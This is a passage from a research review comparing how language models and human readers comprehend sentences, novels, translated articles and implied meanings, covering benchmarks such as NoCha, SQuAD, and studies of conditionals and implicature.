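Forty percent of the questions are about actions that are usually mutual, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. People gave the expected answer less often on these questions in all three sets of human data. In the original data, the odds of an expected answer were about 0.18 times those on the other questions. In the new experiment, the ratio was 0.19 for people who could look back and 0.37 for those who could not. Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models, also gave the expected answer less often on these questions, with ratios of about 0.12 and 0.13.

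Rakshit and colleagues conclude that people and weak models respond to the same hint in the text, much as Alan does when he takes Barb's "I have to work" as a no. This fits the scores, but a model can fail on the same questions as people for a different reason. In one example, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. Mixtral answered yes, explaining that Mary had taken part in the kissing and might have joined in when Cleo kissed Alice. It never mentioned that anyone kissed her back. In the first version of the reanalysis, the researchers call this answer well justified, which seems generous.

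Their objections to how Dentella's team marked the models' longer answers are stronger. For instance, Falcon correctly answered that Andrew was laughed at by Molly, but the team marked this as wrong. Mixtral replied that the text did not contain enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John. The team also marked this as wrong because the expected answer was no, although Mixtral's answer is arguably more careful.

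To check the marking more widely, the researchers recruited 350 people to judge all 840 long answers, with at least five judges for each. They counted the original mark as mistaken if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 answers marked wrong were right, and 54 marked right were wrong. Correcting these marks gives the models a net 137 more right answers, raising their accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

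At least 80% of the judges agreed with the original mark on only 32.7% of the answers. On a further 38%, the judges were too divided to confirm or reject the mark. Majority opinion is a doubtful standard for questions that many people get wrong, but so much disagreement makes the original accuracy figures for long answers unreliable.

The stability scores have a problem too. According to Rakshit and colleagues, the models' replies indicate that they had access to earlier questions and answers when a question was repeated. A chatbot may treat the repetition as a hint that its last answer was wrong and give a different one, whereas people in an online experiment probably realise that a computer is repeating the questions for everyone. No one has tested how much of the models' inconsistency comes from this.

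### Asking for an answer or measuring its probability

Researchers who can read the probabilities a model assigns to tokens can test it without having it write anything, whereas a user sees only the tokens the program picks.

Suppose a model reads the text about Steve, Molly and Donna and is asked whether Molly was kissed. It gives a probability of 0.20 to "No", 0.10 to "Yes" and 0.50 to "Based", the start of a reply such as "Based on the context". If the program picks "Based", the model writes an explanation, which may lead it to the wrong answer. Even if the program could pick only "Yes" or "No", random selection in proportion to the probabilities would produce "Yes" one time in three. But a researcher who compares the two probabilities will count the model as correct, because "No" is twice as likely as "Yes".

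Rakshit and colleagues compared the probability of the whole text followed by the expected answer with that of the same text followed by the other answer. In logarithms, for each answer:

log P(text and answer) = log P(text) + log P(answer, given the text)

The probability of the text is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the answer. Llama 2, which had scored 66% when Dentella's team asked it for answers, gave the expected answer the higher probability on all 40 questions. A general preference for "yes" or "no" cannot explain this, because each is the expected answer to half the questions. The model also favoured the expected answer less strongly on the questions about mutual actions.

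This shows that Llama 2 contained the information needed to answer. The chatbot's wrong answers are still wrong, though, and someone who asks it about a contract will get the written answer rather than the probabilities. The researchers measured probabilities only for Llama 2, so the result may not hold for Bard or Gemini.

The two camps had already argued about using this method to test grammar. Three members of Dentella's team had asked LLMs whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct and reported that the models tended to say yes to everything. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) objected that producing good sentences does not require being able to state the rules behind them. It instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to matched sentences, and found that the models' preferences agreed with human judgements. Leivada,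 Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that judging people and models by different standards overestimates the models.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues then tested what such probabilities measure. They gave eight open-weight models 50 sets of sentences. In one set, John craves a glass of cold water, and the ending is changed to "water cold", which is ungrammatical, "cold tears", which is odd, or "cold laptops", which makes no sense. All eight models assigned significantly lower probability to endings like "cold laptops" than to the ungrammatical ones. Endings like "cold tears" were about as unlikely as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and less likely in the eighth. If probability tracked grammar in particular, the ungrammatical endings should have been the least likely.

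A low probability alone therefore cannot show that a sentence is ungrammatical. This objection is weaker for the Llama 2 result, because the researchers compared two answers to the same question and knew which one the test expected.

Dentella and colleagues faulted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for misjudging sentences such as "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack". Linguists class it as grammatical, since the clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. But Goldberg and colleagues' 120 participants rated it 1.44 on average, on a scale where 7 is fully grammatical. The participants disagreed with the linguists on six of the seven sentences. When Rakshit and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it agreed with the linguists on five of the seven. Seven sentences are too few for a general conclusion, but on these, a model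 that agreed with the linguists would usually disagree with the participants.

### Turkish sentences with two readings

The questions in the Dentella test have an official answer, but Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, studied sentences with two acceptable readings, one of which fits better with what people know about the world. In Turkish, a clause describing a noun comes before it, so one sentence can mean either that a fashion model's bodyguard ran away from reporters or that the model did. The second reading is more plausible because fashion models run away from reporters more often than bodyguards do.

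Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences. In half of them, world knowledge favoured the second noun in the Turkish word order (the bodyguard's position), and in the other half, the first. Separate ratings confirmed which reading was more plausible. Native speakers read each sentence and quickly chose who had done the action. Karakaş recruited 102 people and excluded 16 whose response times were unusually fast or slow.

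To test the models, Karakaş added two short continuations to each sentence, one for each reading, and calculated which was more likely. Each continuation's score is the average log probability of its tokens, so longer continuations are not penalised for their length. The table shows how often people and models chose the second noun.

| Who chose | Second noun more plausible | First noun more plausible | Difference (points) |
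|---|---|---|---|
| 86 people | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, 1.5 billion parameters, adapted to Turkish | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 70% | 90% | −20 |

World knowledge clearly guided the human participants, although they still chose the less plausible reading about 30% of the time. The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is too broad for a study of three small or medium-sized models. Karakaş says the strongest models for Turkish were not practical to run and limits the conclusions to the three models tested.

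The result for Qwen3, the strongest of the three, comes from a pilot with only ten sentences of each kind. At that size, even a difference as large as the human one would not be statistically significant. A finer analysis of Qwen3's probabilities found a significant preference in the wrong direction, so the result was not just noise. But the scoring formula does not correct for how likely each continuation would be without the sentence, so Qwen3's strong preference for the second noun may come partly from the wording. Qwen3 might have done better if Karakaş had asked it who ran away, as the people were asked. That would be the reverse of the Llama 2 case, where the model looked better when judged by its probabilities than by its answers.

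The experiment is therefore good evidence that people combine grammar with world knowledge smoothly, and weak evidence about what current LLMs can do.

### What survives for newer models

The accuracy gap that Dentella and colleagues reported has closed. In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues ran o1-mini and GPT-5 three times each with random selection switched off. Both models gave the expected answer every time, so their answers also did not vary between runs. The questions were already public, so the models may have seen them in training.

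An experiment with other sentences makes memorisation a less likely explanation. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 models questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. People saw each sentence one word at a time, with 0.4 seconds per word, and had five seconds to answer. Each person answered only one question, so nobody could get used to the sentences. The table shows four of the seven kinds.

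| Sentence | Question and expected answer | People | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | GPT-5, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Was the man hunting the deer? No | 13.3% | 32% | 87% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef take someone on? No | 41.7% | 65% | 94% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Whom did the student like? The teacher | 32.3% | 98% | 98% |
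| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Is it all right to ignore head injuries? Yes | 28.0% | 83% | 82% |

Across all seven kinds, people averaged 28.3% and GPT-5 reached 88.9% with high effort. Like Dentella's questions, the sentence about the teacher requires working out who did what to whom, and GPT-5 almost never got this kind wrong. Amouyal and colleagues wrote most of these sentences themselves.

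The human scores are a poor guide to how well people read, partly because of the time limits and partly because of the expected answers. Readers of the deer sentence first assume the man is hunting the deer, then have to revise that when they reach "ran". But when the researchers removed this difficulty by writing that the deer ran into the woods while the man hunted, people still gave the expected "no" only 19.1% of the time. Most people assume that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer, and the test counts this sensible guess as a mistake, as it does with Molly and the kiss.

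Similarly, the head-injury sentence literally means that even the most trivial head injury can be ignored, but people who say it mean the opposite. GPT-5's high score here shows that it can stick to the literal meaning, but a doctor's patient would need it to recognize the intended one.

GPT-5 struggled with sentences that lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, like those about the deer and the chef. At low reasoning effort, it got 46.8% of them right, compared with 93.7% of the rest. More reasoning removed most of the gap, but it did not help every model and often made small ones worse on these sentences. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that LLMs can easily keep many words in memory but have more trouble discarding a first interpretation. They have not tested this idea, and their study included no Anthropic or Gemini models.

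GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the claim that LLMs cannot answer simple questions about who did what is wrong for models of its generation. A narrower version of Dentella's criticism still holds, because the same model could get a short sentence right or wrong depending on how much it reasoned before answering. No yes-or-no test can settle whether a perfect score would amount to understanding.

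## Reading passages and whole novels

### SQuAD and the misleading sentence

A reader of a longer text has to find the relevant part before interpreting it. Dentella's one- and two-sentence texts did not require this step. In SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, answering mostly meant finding the right phrase. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft gave exactly the expected answer to 82.44% and 82.65% of the questions, while people did so for 82.30%. Newspapers reported that computers now read better than humans. By October, Google's BERT had reached 87%.

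The human score was a weak standard. The test's makers had calculated it by comparing one crowd worker's answer to each question with other workers' answers. A worker who marked "movement of the monsoon trough" where the others had marked "monsoon trough" lost the point, and most human misses were of this kind.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already shown in 2017 how little some of these systems understood. They added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage named John Elway. The added sentence gave a quarterback named Jeff Dean the jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean. The average score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

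A program can do well on SQuAD by picking a phrase of the right type, such as a person's name, from the part of the passage that most resembles the question. "Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (Jia and Liang, 2017) includes a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, with this sentence added to the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The rule picks Jeff Dean, but someone who understands the passage would notice that the added sentence gives a jersey number rather than an age. The rule also doesn't help when the answer depends on facts in different chapters, or on something the text never states.

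Today's models accept whole books as input, and developers have often tested them by hiding one odd sentence in a long text and asking the model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on this "needle in a haystack" test but 40% on claims about novels of similar length.

### NoCha: pairs of claims about new novels

That second figure comes from *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). For this test, called NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), 23 people wrote claims about novels they had already read. They wrote the claims in pairs, one true and one false, about the same event or character, so that accepting the true claim means rejecting the false one. The 1,001 pairs cover 67 novels, which average 98,500 words. All but four of the novels were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models of the time were unlikely to know them from training.

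An example on the NoCha website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. A character called Nusis examines a "reagents key" found in a wooden chest, which supposedly opens a portal. The true claim is that she cannot work out what type of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the object is actually a cure for poisoning, not a key.

A model reads the whole novel and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it labels both claims of a pair correctly, so guessing would earn 25% (0.5 × 0.5). A model that called every claim true would get half the claims right and no pairs. Scoring by pairs also catches some lucky answers. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis because it wrongly said the key did not come from the chest. It then correctly rejected the false claim without raising that objection. If the test had contained only the false claim,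 the model would have seemed to understand the episode.

| Model | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |
| Command R, the best open-weight model | 22.5% | 74.4% | 44.3% |

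The models' scores cover different sets of claims, because each model received only the novels that fit its input limit, and the two Gemini models refused about half of the claims. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models attempted, GPT-4o still scored highest, at 58.2%.

Karpinska and colleagues report a human score of 97.4%, which counts single claims rather than pairs. Six people who knew the books checked 152 claims and agreed with the claims' writers on 148. GPT-4o scored about 77% on single claims, the average of its last two columns in the paper's table. If the 152 claims made up 76 pairs, people got between 72 and 74 pairs right, or 95% to 97%. The gap between people and GPT-4o was therefore about 20 points on claims and 40 on pairs.

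### What made the novels hard

For a sample of 121 pairs, readers noted how much of the book someone would need to read to check the claims. The table also includes a second experiment, in which a search program picked the 50 excerpts that best matched the claim and GPT-4o read only those.

| What a reader needs | Share of the pairs | Six commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
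| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The book as a whole | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The first row covers only 15 pairs, so its exact figures mean little, but the order fits the difference between finding text and understanding it. Searching for similar words works when one sentence provides enough evidence, but much less well when the evidence is spread over a novel.

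One of the whole-book claims, about *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, is that Emily Sparrow, who disappeared in 1966, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave open whether the father was John or another man. Much later, in the present-day story, John tells the heroine, the daughter of Emily's baby, that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro called the claim false on the grounds that the book never states who the father was. The model had found the right chapters about Emily but had not combined them with John's confession.

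Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a different mistake on a ghost story, *Inheritance*. The ghost Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. The model rejected a claim that called Clover "benevolent" because the text did not explicitly say so. Most readers would infer that from Clover's actions. But the prompt instructed models to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false, which may have encouraged such a literal reading.

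Longer inputs also made the task harder for some models. Four of the books are short story collections, so the researchers could ask the same questions with either one story or the whole collection as input. With the whole collection, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on pairs fell by up to 44.5 percentage points and the GPT models also did worse, while the Gemini models changed little. The models were least accurate on fantasy and other fiction set in invented worlds (38.8%) and most accurate on historical novels (56.4%). General knowledge is less useful in an invented world, where the reader has to learn the rules from the book.

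The models sometimes gave a correct label with a faulty explanation. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books the researchers had read. Among the correct labels, the explanation contained an error 17% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 22% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case, GPT-4o supported its label by quoting a sentence about a man grabbing the narrator by the neck, but that sentence does not appear in the novel.

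### Later models and later tests

By February 2025 the best NoCha score had risen to 67.4%, according to *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025). That score came from OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and was still far below what people score.

Pham and colleagues also tried to train small models for the task. They had an LLM condense 479 older novels into chapter outlines and write true and false claims from the outlines. Training on these claims raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 27.9% to 76.0% on similar claims about other books, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. NoCha's claims were written by people who had read the novels, and they include details that an outline leaves out.

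Yu, Chung and colleagues reported in *PRELUDE* (August 2025) that newer models had largely mastered NoCha's public part. That part consists of classic novels out of copyright. The models will have seen these novels and many discussions of them in training, so the result does not carry over to new books. A high score on the original pairs for new books would also be harder to interpret now, because a model trained in 2026 may have seen reviews and summaries of a 2023 novel.

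Yu and colleagues tried to prevent memorisation by asking about events that are in no book. Two LLMs generated 795 pieces of backstory for characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the novels well decided whether each one fitted the novel. In one, a hermit teaches a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* magical techniques for marching faster. No event in the novel contradicts this, but the annotators rejected it because the book is largely realistic and none of its generals uses magic. In 88% of cases, the decision needed evidence from more than one part of the story.

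Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, scoring 65.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives "fits" and "contradicts" equal weight. People scored 81.7 on a subset. In the basic set-up, the models had worked examples but no text from the novel, so they relied on what they had memorized of it. When Gemini also received the 40 most relevant excerpts, its score dropped to 60.7. Neither set-up is like having read the book several times, so the comparison with people is not quite a comparison of reading.

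Giving a model the full text seems to work better than giving it search results. *SagaScale* (2026), a test on novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens, reports that models could do much better with the complete book. Most of the 12 models still struggled with the length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The strongest models have since changed, and results from 2026 suggest that book length alone no longer makes them fail. On texts of 128,000 tokens and more, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and some open-weight models did quite well on several basic tasks, but their performance collapsed on harder versions. Because the tasks are partly artificial, these results do not show whether a current model could match a human reader on a new novel. The gap of 2024 has certainly narrowed, but the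 scores on new novels come from older models.

### The same article in another language

The novels in NoCha are in English, the language in which models have seen the most text. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, by Rafael da Silva and Jeff Eicher (2026), examines how comprehension changes when only the language of the text changes. The study used 150 articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which has human translations in an unusually large number of languages. Five models read each article in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages. The questions, expected answers and models' answers were always in English, so a model that reads Quechua well but writes it badly would not lose points.

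The main results cover questions that require inference or a grasp of the whole article. The score, token F1, measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the expected answer, from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.456 when the article was in English and was 0.078 lower, or about 17%, across the 16 other languages. The table gives the languages with the largest drops. It also includes Portuguese, the researchers' example of a language with plenty of digital text, and Swahili, where the score was higher than in Portuguese.

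| Language of the article | Average score | Drop from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.456 | – |
| Swahili | 0.411 | 10% |
| Portuguese | 0.395 | 13% |
| Fon (Benin) | 0.352 | 23% |
| Aymara (Andes) | 0.347 | 24% |
| Ayacucho Quechua (Peru) | 0.336 | 26% |

Every model did worse outside English. GPT-5.6 Terra's score dropped the least, by 0.062, and Claude Sonnet 5's dropped the most, by 0.101, although Claude had the highest score in English. Scores tended to drop more in languages with less digital text (rank correlation −0.59), and the languages ranked in a similar order on a separate set of texts, FLORES-200.

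These averages probably exaggerate the loss for Portuguese and understate it for Fon. The exaggeration comes from scoring answers by how many words they share with the expected English answer. If the expected answer is "He felt discouraged", in the words of the English article, a model that reads the English text can copy it. A model that reads the Portuguese text has to translate, and if it writes "He was disheartened", it scores 0.33 because only "he" matches, though the meaning is the same. The pattern across question types is consistent with this explanation. The drop was largest on questions whose answers a model can copy from the text, and only 0.024 on simple factual checks, where wording does not matter. Human raters compared pairs of answers by the same model to the same question. They preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the 138 cases where they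 had a preference, which confirms a modest difference.

The understatement arises because models can answer some questions without reading the article. On a sample of 36 questions, they scored 0.285 with no article. Adding the English article raised the score by 0.147, the Portuguese one by 0.087, the Aymara one by 0.026 and the Fon one by 0.006. The exact values are unreliable with so few questions, but the Fon text apparently helped the models very little. A score of 0.352 can therefore look like partial understanding even though it consists mostly of good guesses.

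The experiment has no human baseline and compares each model's results only with its own results in English. Still, a literate Fon speaker can read the Fon article, and the models mostly could not. The meaning and the questions were the same in every language, so this failure has more to do with how much Fon was in the models' training data than with any subtlety in the text.

### Which sentences readers and models pick

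A claim about a novel is true or false, but no answer key exists for what readers decide matters in a text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, studied 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 web documents from Glasp, a site where people highlight passages for their own use. The readers had no instructions and, by default, did not see one another's highlights.

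The researchers had 18 models rank every sentence in the same documents by importance and kept each model's top fifth, which is 14 sentences for the median document of 70. If a reader had highlighted more sentences than that, the researchers counted a random sample of the same size. They excluded readers who had highlighted fewer.

Two people can pick the same sentences simply because both favour the opening. To remove this effect, the researchers replaced each chosen sentence at random with others of similar position and length and calculated how much overlap would remain. They subtracted this from the real overlap to get the excess agreement:

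excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences chosen

| Pair | Overlap | Expected from position and length | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 29.2% | 25.2% | 0.040 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 62.3% | 42.0% | 0.203 |

When each selected 14 sentences, two readers had about four in common, while the two models had nearly nine. Most of the readers' overlap was due to sentence position. Beyond that, the readers shared 0.6 of a sentence, about a fifth of the 2.8 that the models shared.

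These two models are an extreme pair, however. The median agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, and the smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did. Part of the contrast also comes from the procedure, which used the models' top choices but a random selection of the readers' choices. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe treated the models' choices the same way as the readers', agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the readers' agreement.

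The models were also given a task, while the readers highlighted for their own purposes. A student and a salesman, for example, will mark different things on the same page. The researchers could not give the readers the models' instructions afterwards, so they changed a model's goal instead. When they asked it to predict what a reader would highlight, rather than rank by importance, its choices agreed with its earlier ones at only 0.102. This was well below its usual agreement with itself, 0.262, but still more than twice the agreement between two readers. Differences in purpose therefore probably explain a good part of the disagreement between people. One of the two researchers also operates the site, and the site's keen highlighters may not be typical readers.

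The best models agree with readers about as much as readers agree with each other, although the paper's title suggests that models fail to match readers. Agreement with readers ranged from 0.006 for a small model to 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.040 between two readers, and no model was reliably above the human figure. GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all released after the main analysis, scored between 0.029 and 0.042.

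### A human standard when readers differ

Humans can score 97% on NoCha partly because it contains only claims that readers agree on. The researchers reviewed all the pairs and settled any claim that looked subjective with its writer. Yu and colleagues needed explicit rules to get their annotators to agree. Annotators had to take a character's statements as true unless the book exposed them as lies, and were not allowed to invent extra events to reconcile a backstory with the plot. Even then, the annotators' kappa was 0.78, and most disagreements arose because they understood a character differently or the novelist had left something open. A model with a perfect score on such a test would have reproduced these annotators' interpretations, including the debatable ones.

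Highlighting has no rules of this kind, and people usually agree little on what to highlight. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 1961 experiment in which people who picked out the important sentences of a text twice made different choices the second time. As with other human ratings, one possible ceiling for models is how well the consensus of other people agrees with a further reader. Here that agreement was 0.056 once the consensus drew on about six readers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% of that level and the median model 37%. The 84% is somewhat inflated because it is the highest result among 18 models, and the ceiling is based on only 15 documents.

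*LitArc-Bench* (2026) applies a similar standard to emotion in fiction. Its researchers had 81 adults rate 39 Chinese literary excerpts as they read, and judged the models' ratings against how well the readers agreed with one another. The models followed many of the rises and falls in emotional intensity, even after the researchers controlled for position in the text and emotional words, but matched the actual ratings less reliably. The researchers warn that a high correlation with readers does not show that a model reads as people do.

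Strong models from rival companies also tend to differ from human readers in the same direction, whereas readers differ from one another in many directions. If an editor asked ten people which parts of a draft mattered, their answers would vary much more than those of ten leading models. An average can hide this difference, and comparing one model with one reader would not reveal it, because a model can still agree with each reader as often as a second reader would.

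## Implied meaning: conditionals and conversation

Tests of implied meaning, like the highlighting study, use people's judgements as the standard, so a gap between a model and people is most meaningful when people largely agree. In one 2026 experiment, several leading models rarely drew an everyday inference that most people drew, and in another, one model did better than native speakers.

### From "if" to "only if"

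Suppose a mother tells her son, "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you." In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so she breaks her word only if he mows the lawn and she doesn't pay. She hasn't said what happens if he doesn't mow, but he will understand that he then gets no money. If she meant to pay him anyway, she had no reason to mention the lawn. If washing the car would also earn the money, she would probably have said so. So mowing is presumably the only way to get paid.

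The son has moved from "if" to "if and only if". The two readings differ in just one case.

| What happens | Fits "if" | Fits "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| He mows, she pays | Yes | Yes |
| He mows, she doesn't pay | No | No |
| He doesn't mow, she pays | Yes | No |
| He doesn't mow, she doesn't pay | Yes | Yes |

The added "only" is an implicature, because the mother can cancel it by saying that she will also pay him for washing the car.

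Some sentences with "if", which linguists call biscuit conditionals, require a different inference. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" means that the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of conditional on 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish and on 25 LLMs. In the critical trials, the condition was false. In one example, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," but nobody mowed the lawn. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, it is true that Paul got the money, and the expected answer is no. In a biscuit trial, Mary says that there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, but he is not. The question is whether there is pizza, and the expected answer is yes.

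| Who answered | Expected "no" on promises | Expected "yes" on biscuit sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 5.6% | 47.2% |

Each model's percentages come from 36 answers, nine in each language.

Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the logical meaning of "if". In logic, a false condition leaves the outcome open, so these models rarely gave either expected answer. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, read nearly every "if" as "only if". That reading works for the lawn example, but in the pizza example it wrongly implies that there is no pizza when John isn't hungry. Falcon tended to answer yes to everything.

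When the condition was true and the text stated the outcome, the models did as well as people. The results were similar in all four languages, and neither a model's architecture nor whether its weights were public predicted its accuracy. Morosi and colleagues conclude that LLMs handle literal meaning accurately but miss the meaning that hearers add from context. Two of the researchers, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada, had also worked on the Dentella test.

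### When a strict answer is reasonable

Someone who hears only Mary's promise could fairly reply that it does not settle whether Paul got the money, since he might have earned it some other way. The instructions did not specify whether the models should answer by strict logic or by what people would ordinarily take the promise to mean.

The word "no" is also ambiguous. It can mean that Paul didn't get the money, or only that Mary's words don't show that he did. A model that always used "no" in the second sense would score well on the lawn example and badly on the pizza example, as would one that treated every "if" as "only if". The researchers had the full written answers, which should sometimes reveal the difference. But they sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, and the models' answers only into true and false, so a model's answer of "can't tell" had no category that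 fit.

People's answers are a weak standard for the biscuit sentences, since 43% of them were not the expected one. A model that always gave the expected answer would match people less closely than one that gave it half the time. People's 88% on promises is a much firmer standard, and the gap between it and Gemini's 11% is real, whatever its cause.

How strongly people draw an inference also depends on the words used. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which people reliably inferred "not all" from "some", but inferred "not hot" from "warm" much less consistently. A test with a single pair of words can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

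Models can also judge conditionals by more than logic. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" may well be true, but it sounds odd because socks have nothing to do with televisions. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) reports that LLMs' ratings of such sentences depended on how probable the second part was given the first and on whether the two parts were connected. The strength of these effects varied with the model and the prompt.

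### Asking what the speaker meant

Experimenters can answer the objection about instructions by asking directly what the speaker believes. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether they would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play. A "no" is hard to defend as caution about logic, because the question is about someone's beliefs.

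The researchers varied only how long each model reasoned before answering. Most models became more literal when they reasoned longer. In 30 of 40 open models, the suggestion that "some" means "not all", or that "or" means "not both", became significantly weaker, while in four it became stronger. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often models chose the suggested meaning when they reasoned at length rather than little or not at all. In the last two columns, the models chose among three options instead of answering yes or no.

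| Model | "Some", yes or no | "Or", yes or no | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

Claude's results reverse depending on the question format. The three-option version asks whether "not all" follows from the sentence, which again prompts models to answer logically, so the yes-or-no columns are better evidence of how models interpret what speakers mean. DeepSeek-V4 with reasoning on also chose "not all" more often.

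The ordinary reading usually appeared early in the reasoning and disappeared as the reasoning continued. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37.2 points more often when the researchers stopped it after 128 tokens, and 21.8 points less often when they stopped it after 1,024. Some experiments suggest that time has the opposite effect on people, although other researchers dispute them. In these experiments, adults with more time were more likely to reject "Some elephants are mammals" on the grounds that all elephants are.

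These results may help explain the split in the conditional experiment. Morosi and colleagues found no difference in average accuracy between reasoning models and others. But of the 11 models they class as reasoning models, seven were in the strictly logical group and two were in the "only if" group. One of those two, GPT-4o mini, is not in fact a reasoning model.

Longer reasoning hurt some kinds of inference but helped with others. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one collection of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. Those inferences depend on the situation, whereas "some" suggests "not all" in almost any context. Kou and colleagues compare each model with itself, so their main results do not show how much reasoning brings a model closest to human readings.

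### Indirect answers, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Early tests of LLMs used replies much like Barb's "I have to work". *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one person asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies, "I wore gloves." The researchers took 600 such exchanges, added "which means yes" or "which means no", and checked which ending a model found more probable. The test is about what the reply means, so a strictly literal reading does not justify a wrong choice.

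People chose the expected ending 86.2% of the time on average. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, did so 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with further training on varied instructions did much better. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4 scored 81.8% with no examples and 86.5% after five worked examples that showed the reasoning.

Some of the human "errors" were defensible. For example, when someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it," the expected answer is yes, but a traveller might reasonably take the reply as a no. GPT-4 got this item wrong under all six prompt wordings when it had examples without reasoning, but right under five of the six when it reasoned first. The researchers kept such doubtful cases in the test and used the human score to measure their difficulty.

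The largest models that Hu and colleagues tested were also highly accurate, and their errors were much like people's. So by 2023, the best models performed close to the human average on short, written examples. Newer tests use longer examples, vary the situation or remove the words altogether.

### Changing the situation

"Don't you feel cold?" can be a real question, an offer or a complaint. In *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a timid house guest says it to a host sitting by an open, draughty window, and most readers understand it as a request to close the window. The researchers kept the question fixed, varied the situation and offered five possible meanings. They dropped any item on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed. This design deals with both parts of the objection, since the instructions ask for the implied comment and the test leaves out cases on which people differ widely.

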